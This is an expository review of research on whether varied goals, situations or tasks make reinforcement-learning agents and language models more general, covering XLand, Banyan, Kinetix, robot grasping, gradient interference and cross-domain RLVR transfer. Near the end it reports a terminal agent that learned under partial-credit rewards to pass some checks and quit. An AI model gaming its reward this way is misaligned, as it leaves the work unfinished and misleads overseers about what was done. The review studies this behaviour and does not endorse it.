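Varied circumstances can require more knowledge than varied goals. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent able to cope with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate *causal* model, which describes what causes what. Richens and colleagues compare this theorem with their own result. Suppose a barometer always falls when a storm is near. An agent that pursues many goals in an unchanging world can rely on this pattern and may never need to know whether one causes the other. If someone might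 tamper with the barometer, the agent needs that causal knowledge.

These theorems suggest that a goal's scope is a poor measure of the knowledge it requires. But like the argument about the pebble collector, they apply only to an agent that already performs well, and they don't show that training would produce one.

### Learning from reward and from prediction

An agent trained on reward alone may discard knowledge that its goal doesn't require, or may never learn what it needs for that goal because the reward gives it too little information. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of the second problem.

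One study used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train networks of four sizes on two simulated bodies, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and the more complicated Humanoid. Each network learned a single task. When the networks were trained on reward alone, increasing their size brought little or no benefit. Some larger networks did worse than smaller ones on HalfCheetah, and scores on Humanoid hardly changed with size. When the networks were also given *predictive targets*, which required them to learn to predict what would happen next, PPO did better at every size on both bodies.

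The HalfCheetah agents with predictive targets did better at the task the reward defined, which is good evidence that agents learn poorly from reward alone. It isn't evidence about general capability, because nobody tested the trained agents on a new goal, such as jumping or walking backwards, to see which had learned more that they could reuse.

The rest of the study used many tasks at once. Its main agent, MR.Q, has a network that turns each observation into an internal description. The network is trained so that this description predicts the next one, the reward and whether the run will end. MR.Q doesn't use these predictions to plan, whereas Newt, the comparison system, learns a world model and plans with it.

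On a combined set of 200 tasks, including robot control and arcade games, MR.Q learned faster than Newt, but the two finished at about the same level. After 2 million steps, MR.Q had a normalised score of 0.11 and Newt had 0.08. On 28 held-out tasks, MR.Q scored 0.13 and Newt 0.09 before any further training, so neither could do much at first. After 200,000 steps of fine-tuning on each task, the averages were 0.62 and 0.55, and MR.Q was ahead on 17 of the 28.

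An agent can therefore get much of the benefit of learning to predict without using its predictions to plan. But MR.Q's lead over Newt is weak evidence for predictive targets in particular. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also tested TD3, a simpler algorithm without the predictive targets or the network that produces the internal description. TD3 matched or beat Newt in all four groups of tasks where they compared the two, so some of MR.Q's lead may come from the underlying algorithm.

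The comparison between MR.Q and TD3 is more informative, though the two agents differ in their networks as well as their targets. MR.Q did better in three of the four groups of tasks and about equally well in the other. The researchers also counted how many independent dimensions they needed to account for 95% of the variation in each agent's internal activity. In two of the groups, the counts were 89 and 66 for MR.Q and 21 and 15 for TD3. TD3, which had no predictive targets, was making far fewer distinctions, as one would expect if training on reward alone did little to encourage them. MR.Q's higher counts went with equal or better performance, though more dimensions don't necessarily mean more useful knowledge.

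Whether predictive targets count as a broader goal depends on which sense of "goal" is meant. They broaden the training objective, because the total that training reduces now includes errors of prediction:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{reward}}+\lambda L_{\text{prediction}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the predictions count. A network trained this way gets a lesson from every step, including steps on which the reward would have taught it almost nothing. But the agent still chooses its actions for the sake of reward. HalfCheetah gains nothing by moving in a way that makes its future easier to predict. What it is trained to bring about is as narrow and as fixed as before.

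So a developer who wanted an agent with one narrow goal would not have to train it on a narrow signal, and the PPO results suggest that doing so would be a mistake even for that one goal. Those results don't show whether prediction in a single task can give an agent knowledge it could use for others. The study of MR.Q and Newt doesn't show this either, because both had already trained on 200 tasks before they encountered the new ones.

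## Whether training on many tasks gives more general agents

MR.Q and Newt were trained on 200 tasks before they encountered anything new. Many researchers expect training on so many tasks to make an agent more general, but in reinforcement learning a "task" usually combines a goal with an environment. Fetching a cup and closing a drawer in the same kitchen are two tasks with different goals, while fetching a cup in two different kitchens is two tasks with the same goal. An agent trained on a thousand tasks may therefore have had anywhere from one goal to a thousand. Even if training on more tasks does make agents more general, that alone is not evidence that narrow goals limit general capability.

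### XLand and AdA

DeepMind made an early attempt to train one agent on an enormous range of tasks in XLand, a family of simulated three-dimensional worlds. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, assembled each task from three parts:

- a world, meaning the layout of floors and ramps and the starting places of objects and players;
- a game, which gives each player a goal;
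- the policies that control the other players.

A goal is a combination of simple relations, such as holding, seeing or being near something, joined by "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is to stay out of sight. The agent receives its own goal as an input and gets a reward of 1 for every step on which that goal is met. A run lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes.

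The agent trained on 700,000 different games, and a program adjusted the choice of tasks as the agent improved. The program had the agent attempt each proposed task ten times and rejected the task if the agent already scored highly or couldn't reliably beat a policy that moved at random. The agent therefore practiced mostly on tasks just within its reach.

Training ran through five generations, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the held-out tasks, and the remaining tasks were impossible for people too. This measure is easy to satisfy, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. A better measure is the agent's average score on tasks that the researchers designed by hand, including capture the flag, which it had never played. That score was 585, at least 65% of the best possible.

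Some of its behaviour looked inventive. In one test, the target was on an upper floor with no ramp, a layout that never appeared in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, then froze it in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues leave open whether the agent was looking for a way up or had simply learned to move objects around when it was stuck.

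They also trained the agent further on new tasks for 100 million steps, about 30 minutes on their hardware. Its scores rose sharply, while agents trained from scratch on the same tasks often failed completely. This speed of learning is better evidence of general capability than the 95% figure, though the new tasks had the same physics and controls.

XLand provides little evidence about goals in particular, because worlds, goals and opponents all varied together and the researchers didn't train a comparison agent on one goal in the same worlds. Variety wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers drew tasks at random from the same range instead of selecting them to suit the agent, the score it met or exceeded on 90% of test tasks fell by about 65%. Without this selection and a reward scheme that encouraged exploration, the agent learned nothing useful early in training.

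DeepMind's next agent of this kind, AdA (2023), improved over several attempts at the same unfamiliar task, at a pace its developers compared with that of human players. Seth and colleagues cite it as an example of *in-context learning*, in which an agent improves by using what it has just observed while its weights stay frozen. Few-shot prompting of a language model works similarly. But an agent with frozen weights can learn during a test only from what fits in its memory. XLand and AdA did not show what happens when an agent with this kind of training has to keep learning through successive sets of new tasks.

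### One kind of variety at a time

Seth and colleagues built the grid world Banyan to test whether training on many tasks gives more general agents, and which kinds of variety matter. The recipe for a goal object can have up to six levels. The agent never sees the recipe, so it has to learn what each combination of objects makes. Some wrong combinations use up an ingredient the recipe needs, which ends the attempt with a reward of −1.

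In the basic experiment, an agent trained on one set of tasks and then moved to a second set with new layouts, new objects or new recipe structures, but never more than one of these. The researchers measured the *transfer gap*:

$$\Delta=S_{\text{start}}(\text{new set})-S_{\text{end}}(\text{old set})$$

where $S$ is the agent's success rate. If an agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts at the end of the old set and 30% at the start of the new one, the gap is −0.5.

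The training set contained from 1 to 10,000 layouts or choices of objects, or from 1 to 256 recipe structures. Every agent trained on it for 100 million steps, so agents with more varied tasks had no more practice in total. The gap shrank towards zero as the variety of layouts, objects or recipe structures increased, under two quite different learning algorithms. One algorithm works by predicting future reward, and its predictions on the new tasks were also more accurate after more varied training.

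A gap of zero means only that the agent did as well on the new tasks as on the old ones, so an agent that succeeded in 20% of both would also have no gap. The new tasks also always differed from the old ones in the same way that the old ones differed from each other. An agent that had practised on 10,000 layouts could handle another layout, but the experiment didn't test whether it could handle another recipe.

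Variety reduced the gap less in PointMass, a simulation in which the agent steers a point that carries objects to a station and combines them there. With one choice of objects in the first set, the gap was about −0.95, meaning that the agent lost nearly all of its success at the switch. With 1,000 choices, the gap was still about −0.5.

These experiments come close to a fair test of variety, since the agents had the same algorithm, number of steps and physical rules. They don't isolate the effect of varying the goals, because new objects and recipes also change the situations. But varying the layouts without changing the goals was enough to prepare agents for unfamiliar layouts, so at least that benefit doesn't depend on adding goals.

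### Ten sets of tasks in a row

Greater variety had a drawback when the tasks kept changing. Seth and colleagues trained agents on ten sets of tasks in succession, for 100 million steps each. Each set contained $n$ layouts and $n$ of the longest recipes, so $n=16$ gave 256 combinations and $n=256$ gave 65,536.

With $n=16$, agents got better from set to set. Their success rate at the end of a set rose from about 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With $n=256$, agents started each new set at about the level they had reached on the last one, as the basic experiment would lead one to expect, but then hardly improved. Their success rate was 0.79 at the end of the third set and 0.81 at the end of the tenth. In between, success on the tenth set fell steadily as variety increased:

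| Layouts and recipes in each set ($n$) | Success at the end of the tenth set |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 0.81 |

Part of this pattern could arise because agents with more recipes had less practice on each one. At $n=16$, each recipe gets about 6.25 million of the 100 million steps, compared with about 390,000 at $n=256$. The researchers measured each agent's success on the tasks it had just practised, so an agent with 16 recipes had much more opportunity to master each one.

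But limited practice can't explain everything. At the end of the sequence, the agents with $n=256$ succeeded in about 93% of attempts on the *first* set, up from 77% right after training on it. They succeeded in only 81% on the tenth set, which they had just practised for the same number of steps. The researchers suggest that an agent keeps refining its knowledge of what all the sets have in common, in terms it learned from the earliest ones, and becomes less able to learn what is specific to a new set. They haven't tested this explanation, but it is consistent with the way early goals persisted in Brown and Young's maze agents.

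Larger networks and a different type of memory didn't remove the problem. Neither did replacing little-used parts of the network during training, returning to earlier sets for extra practice, or giving each set its own output layer. In every case, agents with the most varied tasks still stopped improving. With separate output layers, they also lost the improvement on old tasks.

This result may be compatible with XLand, where varied training made later learning much faster, because the two studies used different comparisons. Stooke and colleagues compared their agent with agents that had no earlier training, while Seth and colleagues compared a great deal of variety with a moderate amount. The results can both hold if some variety is much better than none but too much slows learning. Which agent is more general then depends on the measure. An agent trained on the most varied tasks loses the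 least performance on new ones, but after 100 million steps of practice, an agent with narrower training performs better.

### One goal in many situations

The ten-set experiment in Banyan changed layouts and recipes together, so the goals varied along with the situations. Seth and colleagues repeated it in Kinetix, where every physics puzzle has the same goal of bringing a green shape to a blue one. Agents again trained for 100 million steps on each of ten sets. Each set contained between 1 and 65,536 puzzles, and no puzzle appeared in more than one set.

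The results followed the same pattern. With 256 puzzles per pool, agents kept improving from pool to pool but forgot much of what they had learned on the first. With 65,536 puzzles per pool, their improvement levelled off, but by the end they did better on the first pool than when they had finished training on it. Success rates were lower than in Banyan throughout, and each setting had only three runs.

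An agent with one fixed goal kept its old skills when its situations varied enough, and it also became slower to master new puzzles. Because the goal never changed, the experiment isolates the effect of varied situations, and varied goals can't have caused either result. Testing the effect of varied goals would require training another agent on the same puzzles, sometimes to bring green to blue and sometimes to keep them apart.

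Here too, agents trained on smaller pools got far more practice on each puzzle. A run lasts at most 256 steps, so 100 million steps allow roughly 1,500 full-length runs on each of 256 puzzles, but only about six on each of 65,536. An agent can memorize a puzzle's solution in 1,500 attempts, but with six it has to rely on methods that work for many puzzles. The higher scores with smaller pools may therefore reflect memory for particular puzzles more than skill at physics, which would also explain why the agents' scores fell so much when the pool changed.

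The Kinetix result suggests that a developer who wanted a capable agent with one narrow goal could train it by keeping the goal fixed and varying the situations. However, Kinetix is a very limited environment, and success in it requires no language, no memory of distant events and no interaction with other agents.

### Robots that pick things up

The agents in these experiments learned from scratch, but robot developers increasingly start from a model that already has some broad ability. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) took π0.5, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, and trained it further in simulated homes. The robot had to grasp and lift a named object, such as a ladle or a cup, and initially succeeded about 30% of the time.

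The researchers trained the model on 1, 4, 16, 64 or 144 tasks. Apart from the single tasks, each set combined equal numbers of objects and scenes, so the 144 tasks placed each of 12 objects in each of 12 scenes. They also compared training methods. The simplest fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts. Two others used a critic to rate possible actions. One left the model unchanged and had the robot carry out the highest-rated of 32 proposed actions. The other used the critic's ratings to guide changes to the model.

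With both methods that used a critic, success on held-out tasks rose with the number of training tasks. The largest gains over the original model were 58 percentage points for familiar objects in new scenes and 39 points for objects absent from training. Fine-tuning on successful attempts improved success on held-out tasks much less, even with the same training tasks, so the number of tasks explains only part of the gains.

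The amount of data also grew with the number of tasks. The robot made 20 attempts at each task in each of ten rounds, so it made 200 attempts when trained on one task and 28,800 when trained on 144. The main experiment did not include an agent that made 28,800 attempts at one task, which would be the proper comparison for measuring the effect of variety.

A smaller experiment did hold the amount of data constant. One robot trained on a single object, a box, in eight scenes, and another trained on eight objects in one scene each. The first robot beat the second by 6.6 points with a box in new scenes, and the second beat the first by 9.4 points with new objects. Each kind of variety therefore helped most with the same kind of novelty, but only variety of objects eventually raised success above the original model's on both tests.

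"Lift the ladle" and "lift the box" differ in both the instruction and the grip required, so the gains could come from varying either. The results for individual objects suggest that the grip mattered more. Success with forks and knives improved once the training tasks included spatulas, which have a similar shape, and success with wine bottles improved mainly when the tasks included soap dispensers and other bottle-like objects. If practice at following varied instructions were the cause, the gains should have depended less on shape.

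The improvement disappeared when the tasks had little in common. On LIBERO, a set of robot tasks with very different layouts, movements and goals, training on up to 64 tasks did not improve performance on held-out ones. Fine-tuning on successful attempts made the robot considerably worse at the held-out tasks.

Korniak and colleagues also tested whether a critic that had learned from 64 tasks would learn new ones faster. It gave the robot a much better start than an untrained critic did, but the untrained critic caught up after one round of practice and then overtook it. They suspect that the trained critic had lost some of its capacity to learn. Banyan's most varied agents showed the same pattern in a very different system.

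Training on many tasks at once did save computation. With the same amount of data, one run on 16 tasks performed about as well on them as 16 separate runs, with 2.9 times fewer adjustments to the weights. Something the robot learned from one task must have helped with others, or the shared run would have needed about as many adjustments as the separate ones.

### When tasks pull in different directions

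Learning one task can also interfere with learning another. For each task, training computes a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the weights would most improve performance. Training on several tasks at once adds their gradients together, and where these point in opposite directions, they cancel out.

Suppose a robot walks down a corridor to a junction. In task A the exit is on the left, and in task B it is on the right. Let one weight control how strongly the robot walks forward and another how strongly it turns left. The two gradients might be

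$$g_A=(1,\,2),\qquad g_B=(1,\,-2)$$

Both tasks call for more walking, but A calls for more turning left and B for less. The sum is $(2,0)$, so the robot learns to walk to the junction and learns nothing about which way to turn. Researchers measure such conflict by the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

$$\cos(g_A,g_B)=\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{|g_A|\,|g_B|}=\frac{1-4}{5}=-0.6$$

The value is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If walking mattered more and turning less, with gradients of $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, the value would be 0.6 and the tasks would mostly help each other.

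A common remedy, *gradient projection*, removes from each gradient the part that directly opposes the other gradient. Here, the gradients become $(1.6,\,0.8)$ and $(1.6,\,-0.8)$. Their sum is $(3.2,\,0)$, so the robot learns to walk faster, but the turns still cancel. To solve both tasks, the network has to use its information about the current task to turn differently in each. A network can learn this, but it has to do so with weights that the tasks push in opposite directions.

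A world model avoids this conflict, since turning left has the same result whichever exit the robot wants. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, build an argument on this. Let $d_{\text{dyn}}$ be the number of steps it takes to learn how the body moves and $d_{\text{rew}}$ the number it takes to learn what one task rewards. For $K$ tasks, the totals are

$$N_{\text{separate}}=K(d_{\text{dyn}}+d_{\text{rew}}),\qquad N_{\text{shared}}=d_{\text{dyn}}+K\,d_{\text{rew}}$$

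If an agent needs 900,000 steps to learn to predict how its body behaves and another 10,000 to learn each task's reward, learning each of nine tasks from scratch takes 8.19 million steps in total. Reusing what it learned about its body across the tasks reduces the total to 0.99 million.

To test the idea, the researchers trained a simulated humanoid on tasks such as standing, walking, running and climbing stairs. Their agent learns a world model and uses it to search for good actions. They trained it on one, four or nine tasks at once and compared its average score on the same eight tasks. The score rose with the number of training tasks. They say the total number of steps was equal, but it isn't clear whether they mean steps per task or steps across all tasks. If they mean steps per task, the nine-task agent had nine times as much experience of moving the body as the one-task agent, which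 could explain much of its higher score. They didn't test the agents on tasks they hadn't been trained on, so the result shows how well practice carries over between training tasks, not how general the agent became.

The formula for separate learning assumes the worst case, in which agents without a world model share nothing between tasks. The paper's tables suggest that this assumption is too pessimistic. They include scores for multitask and single-task versions of BRC, an algorithm that learns without a world model. The multitask version scored higher on 17 of the 23 humanoid tasks. With hands attached to the body, for example, it scored 840 for standing, compared with 316 for the single-task version. The single-task version scored higher for walking, 771 to 515. BRC uses a very large network, which may reduce interference between conflicting tasks.

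Interference seems to be worse when tasks share less. *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on recorded runs of up to 160 tasks from three collections, with several kinds of simulated body. As the number of tasks rose from 10 to 160, the average score fell from 82 to 61 for a small network and from 88 to 72 for one more than a hundred times larger. Each task had its own recordings, so the decline wasn't due to a lack of data on any task, but each task may have received a smaller share of the training.

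The similarity between each task's gradient and the combined gradient also fell as tasks were added. Kong and colleagues treat this as a sign of growing conflict, which is only partly justified, because the similarity would fall even if no tasks conflicted. If $N$ gradients have equal length and are at right angles to one another, each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{N}$ with their sum, which is 0.32 for 10 tasks and 0.08 for 160. The decline in scores is stronger evidence that the tasks interfered.

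To address this, they divided the network. They first trained a shared part on all the tasks, then added *experts*, smaller sub-networks that each learned a small group of tasks, and finally trained a *router* to decide how much weight to give each expert. Adding experts kept improving performance after enlarging the shared network had stopped helping. A system that handles 160 tasks well may therefore be partly a collection of specialists.

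### Specialists and generalists on the specialist's own task

The most direct way to test whether breadth reduces performance is to compare a generalist with specialists on the specialists' own tasks. *Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 26 Atari video games. Its single agent, which also combines shared parts with experts, averaged 110.4% on a scale where 100% is the score of a human player. Twenty-six separate agents, with twice as many parameters in total, averaged 114.2%. The specialists used an older network design, so some of the generalist's score may be due to better engineering.

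Specialists outperformed a generalist by much more in a study of a robot hand. Lee, Heo and Yang (2026), in *UniDex-ViTac*, trained ten specialists in simulation, each to grasp one object, lift it 20 centimetres and hold it for three seconds. They then collected 10,000 successful runs and trained a single policy to imitate them. The specialists succeeded in 94.3% of attempts and the generalist in 68.3%.

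The specialists had much more information than the generalist. In the simulation they received the exact position, speed, mass and friction of the object, along with a recorded human movement to follow. The generalist had only what a real robot would have: a depth camera's view, the position of its own joints and four signals that showed which fingertips were touching something. Knowing an object's exact position would help any policy to grasp it, so the 26-point gap doesn't measure how much performance is lost by being general.

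In a closer comparison, Lee and colleagues trained one policy by reinforcement learning on all ten objects, with the same information, rewards and network settings as the specialists. It trained for 10,000 rounds, the same total as the ten specialists, which had 1,000 each. It reached only 56.0%, so the specialists' lead was larger than when they had an advantage in information. The 56.0% comes from the end of training rather than the final test, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

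| Comparison | Specialists | One policy | Do the goals differ? | Were data and compute equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games | 114.2% | 110.4% | Yes | Different network designs |
| Humanoid, BRC | Ahead on 6 tasks | Ahead on 17 tasks | Yes | Unclear |
| Picking up objects in simulated homes | Slightly ahead | Slightly behind | Only in the object named | Same data per task, less compute for one policy |
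| Robot hand, policy that imitates specialists | 94.3% | 68.3% | No | No, and specialists had more information |
| Robot hand, policy trained by reinforcement | 94.3% | 56.0% | No | Nearly |

The gaps between generalist and specialist agents are widest in the study where every task had the same goal. The robot hand always had to lift and hold an object, and only the object and the movement to copy changed. The difficulty therefore came from the variety of situations that one network of the same size had to handle. In the Atari games and the humanoid tasks, where the goals differed, a single agent came close to the specialists or beat them. Five comparisons with such different designs can't establish a rule, but they show no sign that generalists do worse because they have several goals.

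Training specialists and then combining them also did better than training one policy on everything (68.3% against 56.0%), even though the combined policy had much less information. This is probably because each specialist could learn without interference from the other nine objects. The combined policy then worked on a real robot without further training, succeeding in 42 of 60 attempts with objects from its training and 31 of 50 with new ones.

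A specialist's lead on its own task doesn't show how well it would do on another. Lee and colleagues didn't test their specialists on one another's objects, but Korniak and colleagues tested robots outside the single task they had trained on. Practice with one object in one scene made the robots much better at that task. With unfamiliar objects, however, they succeeded less often than before the training, so narrow training had reduced the breadth of ability the model already had.

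## Language models trained by reinforcement on one kind of problem

The robots that practised with one object became worse at lifting unfamiliar ones. Developers often give language models similarly narrow practice, usually in mathematics or programming, where a program can check the answers, but this tends to raise the models' scores on other kinds of problems. There are exceptions, and researchers disagree about whether this training creates new ability or brings out ability the model already had.

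### Eight answers to one problem

Suppose a developer trains a model on this problem: three pens cost £2, so how much do twelve cost? Most studies of RLVR use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which works in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers, say eight, each with its working. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
2. A program reads the final figure in each answer and gives a score of 1 if it is £8 and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of the eight are right.
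3. The algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group.
4. Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. A cap on each update stops a few lucky answers from changing the model too much.

The comparison in step 3 gives answer $i$, with score $R_i$, an *advantage* of

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight answers were right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only on problems the model already solves some of the time.

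Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a fairly clean test of how a narrow reward affects a general system, because the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and researchers can start every run from the same model. But the goal of getting the right answer is the same in mathematics and logic, so adding subjects mostly increases the variety of problems rather than the variety of goals.

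### Gains in other subjects

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built more than 100 generators that produce endless problems of a given type and check the answers. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on one category of problem each and tested them on others. Training on algorithmic problems, such as search and optimisation, raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. The losses were small. Training on algebra or games lowered the score on ARC, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids, by about two percentage points.

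One of these gains is hard to explain as a transfer of skill. Training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points, but raised success at a held-out game only from 0 to 3.3%. The model may instead have learned to format its answers as the marking program required, which earned a bonus in training.

A *transfer matrix* shows such effects systematically, with a row for each subject used in training and a column for each subject tested. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects. These were the changes in percentage points between the first and last training steps:

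| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on each subject improved scores in all the others, but by very different amounts. Logic training raised mathematics scores almost as much as mathematics training did, while puzzle scores barely rose unless the model trained on puzzles.

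Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar split with larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and 32B. They used 3,000 problems from each of six subjects and left out the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so nothing in the objective protected other abilities. Training on other subjects raised scores in mathematics, programming and science. Scores in logic, questions about tables and predicting a program's output improved much less without training in the subject itself. Scores rose more on easy tests than on hard ones.

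The researchers suspect that the difference comes from pre-training, which includes a lot of mathematics, code and science. Neither they nor Yang and colleagues tested this by varying the pre-training data. If the researchers are right, a narrow reward helps mainly in subjects where the model already has broad knowledge.

The subject that developers choose for training also matters. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compared several subjects, using equal amounts of data for each, and found that training on tables was among the most helpful to the others, while training on mathematics helped them least. In *Tmax* (2026), a model practised only tasks in a computer terminal, where the user types commands. Its scores also rose on other tasks, and it worked out how to use the terminal for geometry problems from a mathematics competition. A terminal is useful for many kinds of problem,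 which explains that gain.

### Format or ability

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 mathematics problems. The model's average score on two sets of logic puzzles rose from 9.07% to 24.08%, while its average on two programming tests fell from 67.46% to 60.60%. The separate scores show a more complicated pattern than mathematics training simply helping with puzzles and hurting programming.

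Much of the gain in puzzles came from one set, on which the score rose from 0.27% to 21.46%. Training on programming raised the same score to 31.24%, and a version of the model that Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 31.50% with no extra training. The original model therefore probably scored almost zero more because it failed to answer in the required form than because it could not reason. One programming score fell from 64.80% to 39.20%, but the other rose from 70.12% to 82.00%, and a general loss of programming ability should have lowered both.

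In another of their experiments, the instruction-following model was trained on one type of puzzle and then given a mathematics test. It scored 73.2% when the prompt had the same layout as in training, but 1.8% with a different standard layout. Someone who ran only the second test would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost its mathematical ability.

Some gains come from more than better formatting. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), training a model to produce counterexamples raised its score on school mathematics problems from 83% to 88%. The starting model already formatted its answers to those problems correctly, so it had little to gain from a better format. The improvement came only with reinforcement; imitating worked examples did not help (82%). The five-point gain is much smaller than most of the gains in the transfer matrices, which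 suggests that format accounts for a good part of those larger gains.

### When training in one subject hurts another

*Negative transfer* occurs when training on one task makes a model worse at another. Yang and colleagues found a strong case by changing only the order of training. A model trained on science alone scored 38.3% on the science test. Training on mathematics first raised that to 40.8%, but training on mathematics afterwards cut it to 25.4%. Both two-stage models trained on the same problems for the same rewards, so the narrowness of the reward cannot explain the 15-point gap between them. Science and logic also interfered with each other. Logic scores fell by 5.1 points when science came after logic and by 7.6 points when science came first.

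The difficulty of the training problems can matter too. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on mathematics problems of all levels and another mainly on hard ones. The second model did better in a mathematics competition (21.7% against 15.8%) but worse on an easy programming test (73.1% against 82.3%). Both models had the same goal, but the narrower range of problems made the second more specialised.

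Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gym-V*, studied transfer between visual tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a drawn graph. They trained a model on one of six categories and tested it on held-out tasks from all six. To summarise how much a category $s$ helps, they define its *transfer breadth* as

$$B(s)=\sum_t\max(0,\Delta_{s\to t})$$

where $\Delta_{s\to t}$ is the change in the score on category $t$ after training on $s$. They conclude that broad training transfers and narrow training can hurt. Cognition tasks, which involve mental rotation and completing patterns, had the greatest breadth. Geometry had the least and also lowered the scores on algorithmic tasks, graphs and puzzles.

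The formula has two weaknesses. It counts losses as zero, and it includes the gain in the category used for training, which isn't transfer to another category. Leaving out that gain changes the ranking:

| Trained on | Number of tasks in the category | Transfer breadth | Breadth without the category itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 21 | 28.7 | 27.8 |
| Graphs | 23 | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| Puzzles | 23 | 28.6 | 21.7 |
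| Logic | 17 | 27.2 | 18.2 |
| Cognition | 10 | 33.1 | 16.4 |
| Geometry | 8 | 17.1 | 10.5 |

In the corrected figures, Cognition drops from first to fifth. They still support the researchers' conclusion, perhaps more clearly, because the three categories with the most tasks now come first and the two with the fewest come last. Six categories are too few to prove a rule, and they differ in many ways besides size. Meng and colleagues suggest that many geometry tasks can teach a model to read a number straight off the picture, a habit that fails on tasks that need several steps.

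Similar habits may explain results on conversational tasks. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that training a small model to haggle in one simulated market raised its score in another from 0.174 to 0.491. Training on arranging calendars caused large drops in performance at haggling and in job interviews. Haggling rewards holding out for a better deal, so a model that has practised finding a time that suits everyone may concede too soon, though the scores alone cannot confirm this.

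### Rising scores and falling generalisation

A reward can also teach a model to stop before the job is done. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on terminal tasks, each with a set of automatic checks. In an early experiment, they gave partial credit:

$$r=0.5\times(\text{share of checks passed})+0.5\times(\text{1 if all passed, otherwise 0})$$

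An agent that passes eight checks out of ten and declares itself finished receives a reward of 0.4, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would give it 0. During training, the agent's reward and its scores on held-out tasks of the same kind rose, but its scores on outside benchmarks fell. Its outputs also became shorter, and its records showed that it had learned to satisfy some of the checks and quit.

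This agent had started from supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. When the researchers started from a more varied and much larger set and kept everything else the same, reinforcement improved the outside scores, even with partial credit. They suggest that an agent with more of the necessary skills has less need for shortcuts. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the set's variety from the effect of its size.

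A second experiment used cleaner tasks and two sets of about 13,600 examples each, one narrow and one varied. After supervised fine-tuning on these sets, the two models performed about equally well, but the one trained on the varied set was clearly ahead after reinforcement learning. The breadth of a model's earlier training can therefore determine how much it gains from the same reward.

Yao and colleagues also reduced the number of subjects during reinforcement itself. Before reinforcement, the model solved 32.3% of a mixed set of held-out tasks. Training on eight subjects raised this to 53.9%, and training on only two, debugging and system administration, raised it to 49.2%. The two-subject model trained on about 800 tasks rather than about 3,500, which may explain part of its slightly lower score. It still improved on subjects it had never practised, such as data processing, where its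 score rose from 29.2% to 47.7%.

### One subject or a mixture

Many comparisons of single-subject and mixed training use more data for the mixture. Cheng and colleagues found that mixed training matched or beat training on each subject alone, but they used 18,000 problems for the mixture and 3,000 for each single subject. Their result shows that adding 15,000 problems from other subjects did little harm, but not that a mixture is better for the same amount of training. They also kept the version of each model with the best average over all subjects, which may have understated how well the single-subject models could do in their own subjects.

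In Li and colleagues' study, too, the amount of training data grew with each added subject. Training on mathematics, programming and puzzles together gave the best overall average, 56.57%, compared with 50.72% for puzzles alone. But on puzzles, the model trained on all three subjects scored 49.73% and the model trained only on puzzles scored 61.98%, so the additional data did not make up for the loss of specialisation.

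Yang and colleagues provide the fairest comparison of overall scores. Three specialist models, one trained on mathematics, one on science and one on logic, averaged 69.73% on their own subjects. A single model trained on a mix of the same three sets of problems averaged 71.94%. It scored two points lower than the specialist in mathematics, slightly higher in science and seven points higher in logic. Models trained on the three subjects one after another averaged between 56.34% and 69.99%, depending on the order. Mixing the problems avoided most of the interference that the worst orders caused.

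At a fixed budget, mixed training does less well on a subject that gains nothing from the others. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) reports that reasoning subjects helped one another, but that instruction following neither helped them nor gained from them. Instruction following made up 19% of the mixture, and mixed training fell short on it by 9.2 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 4.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter model.

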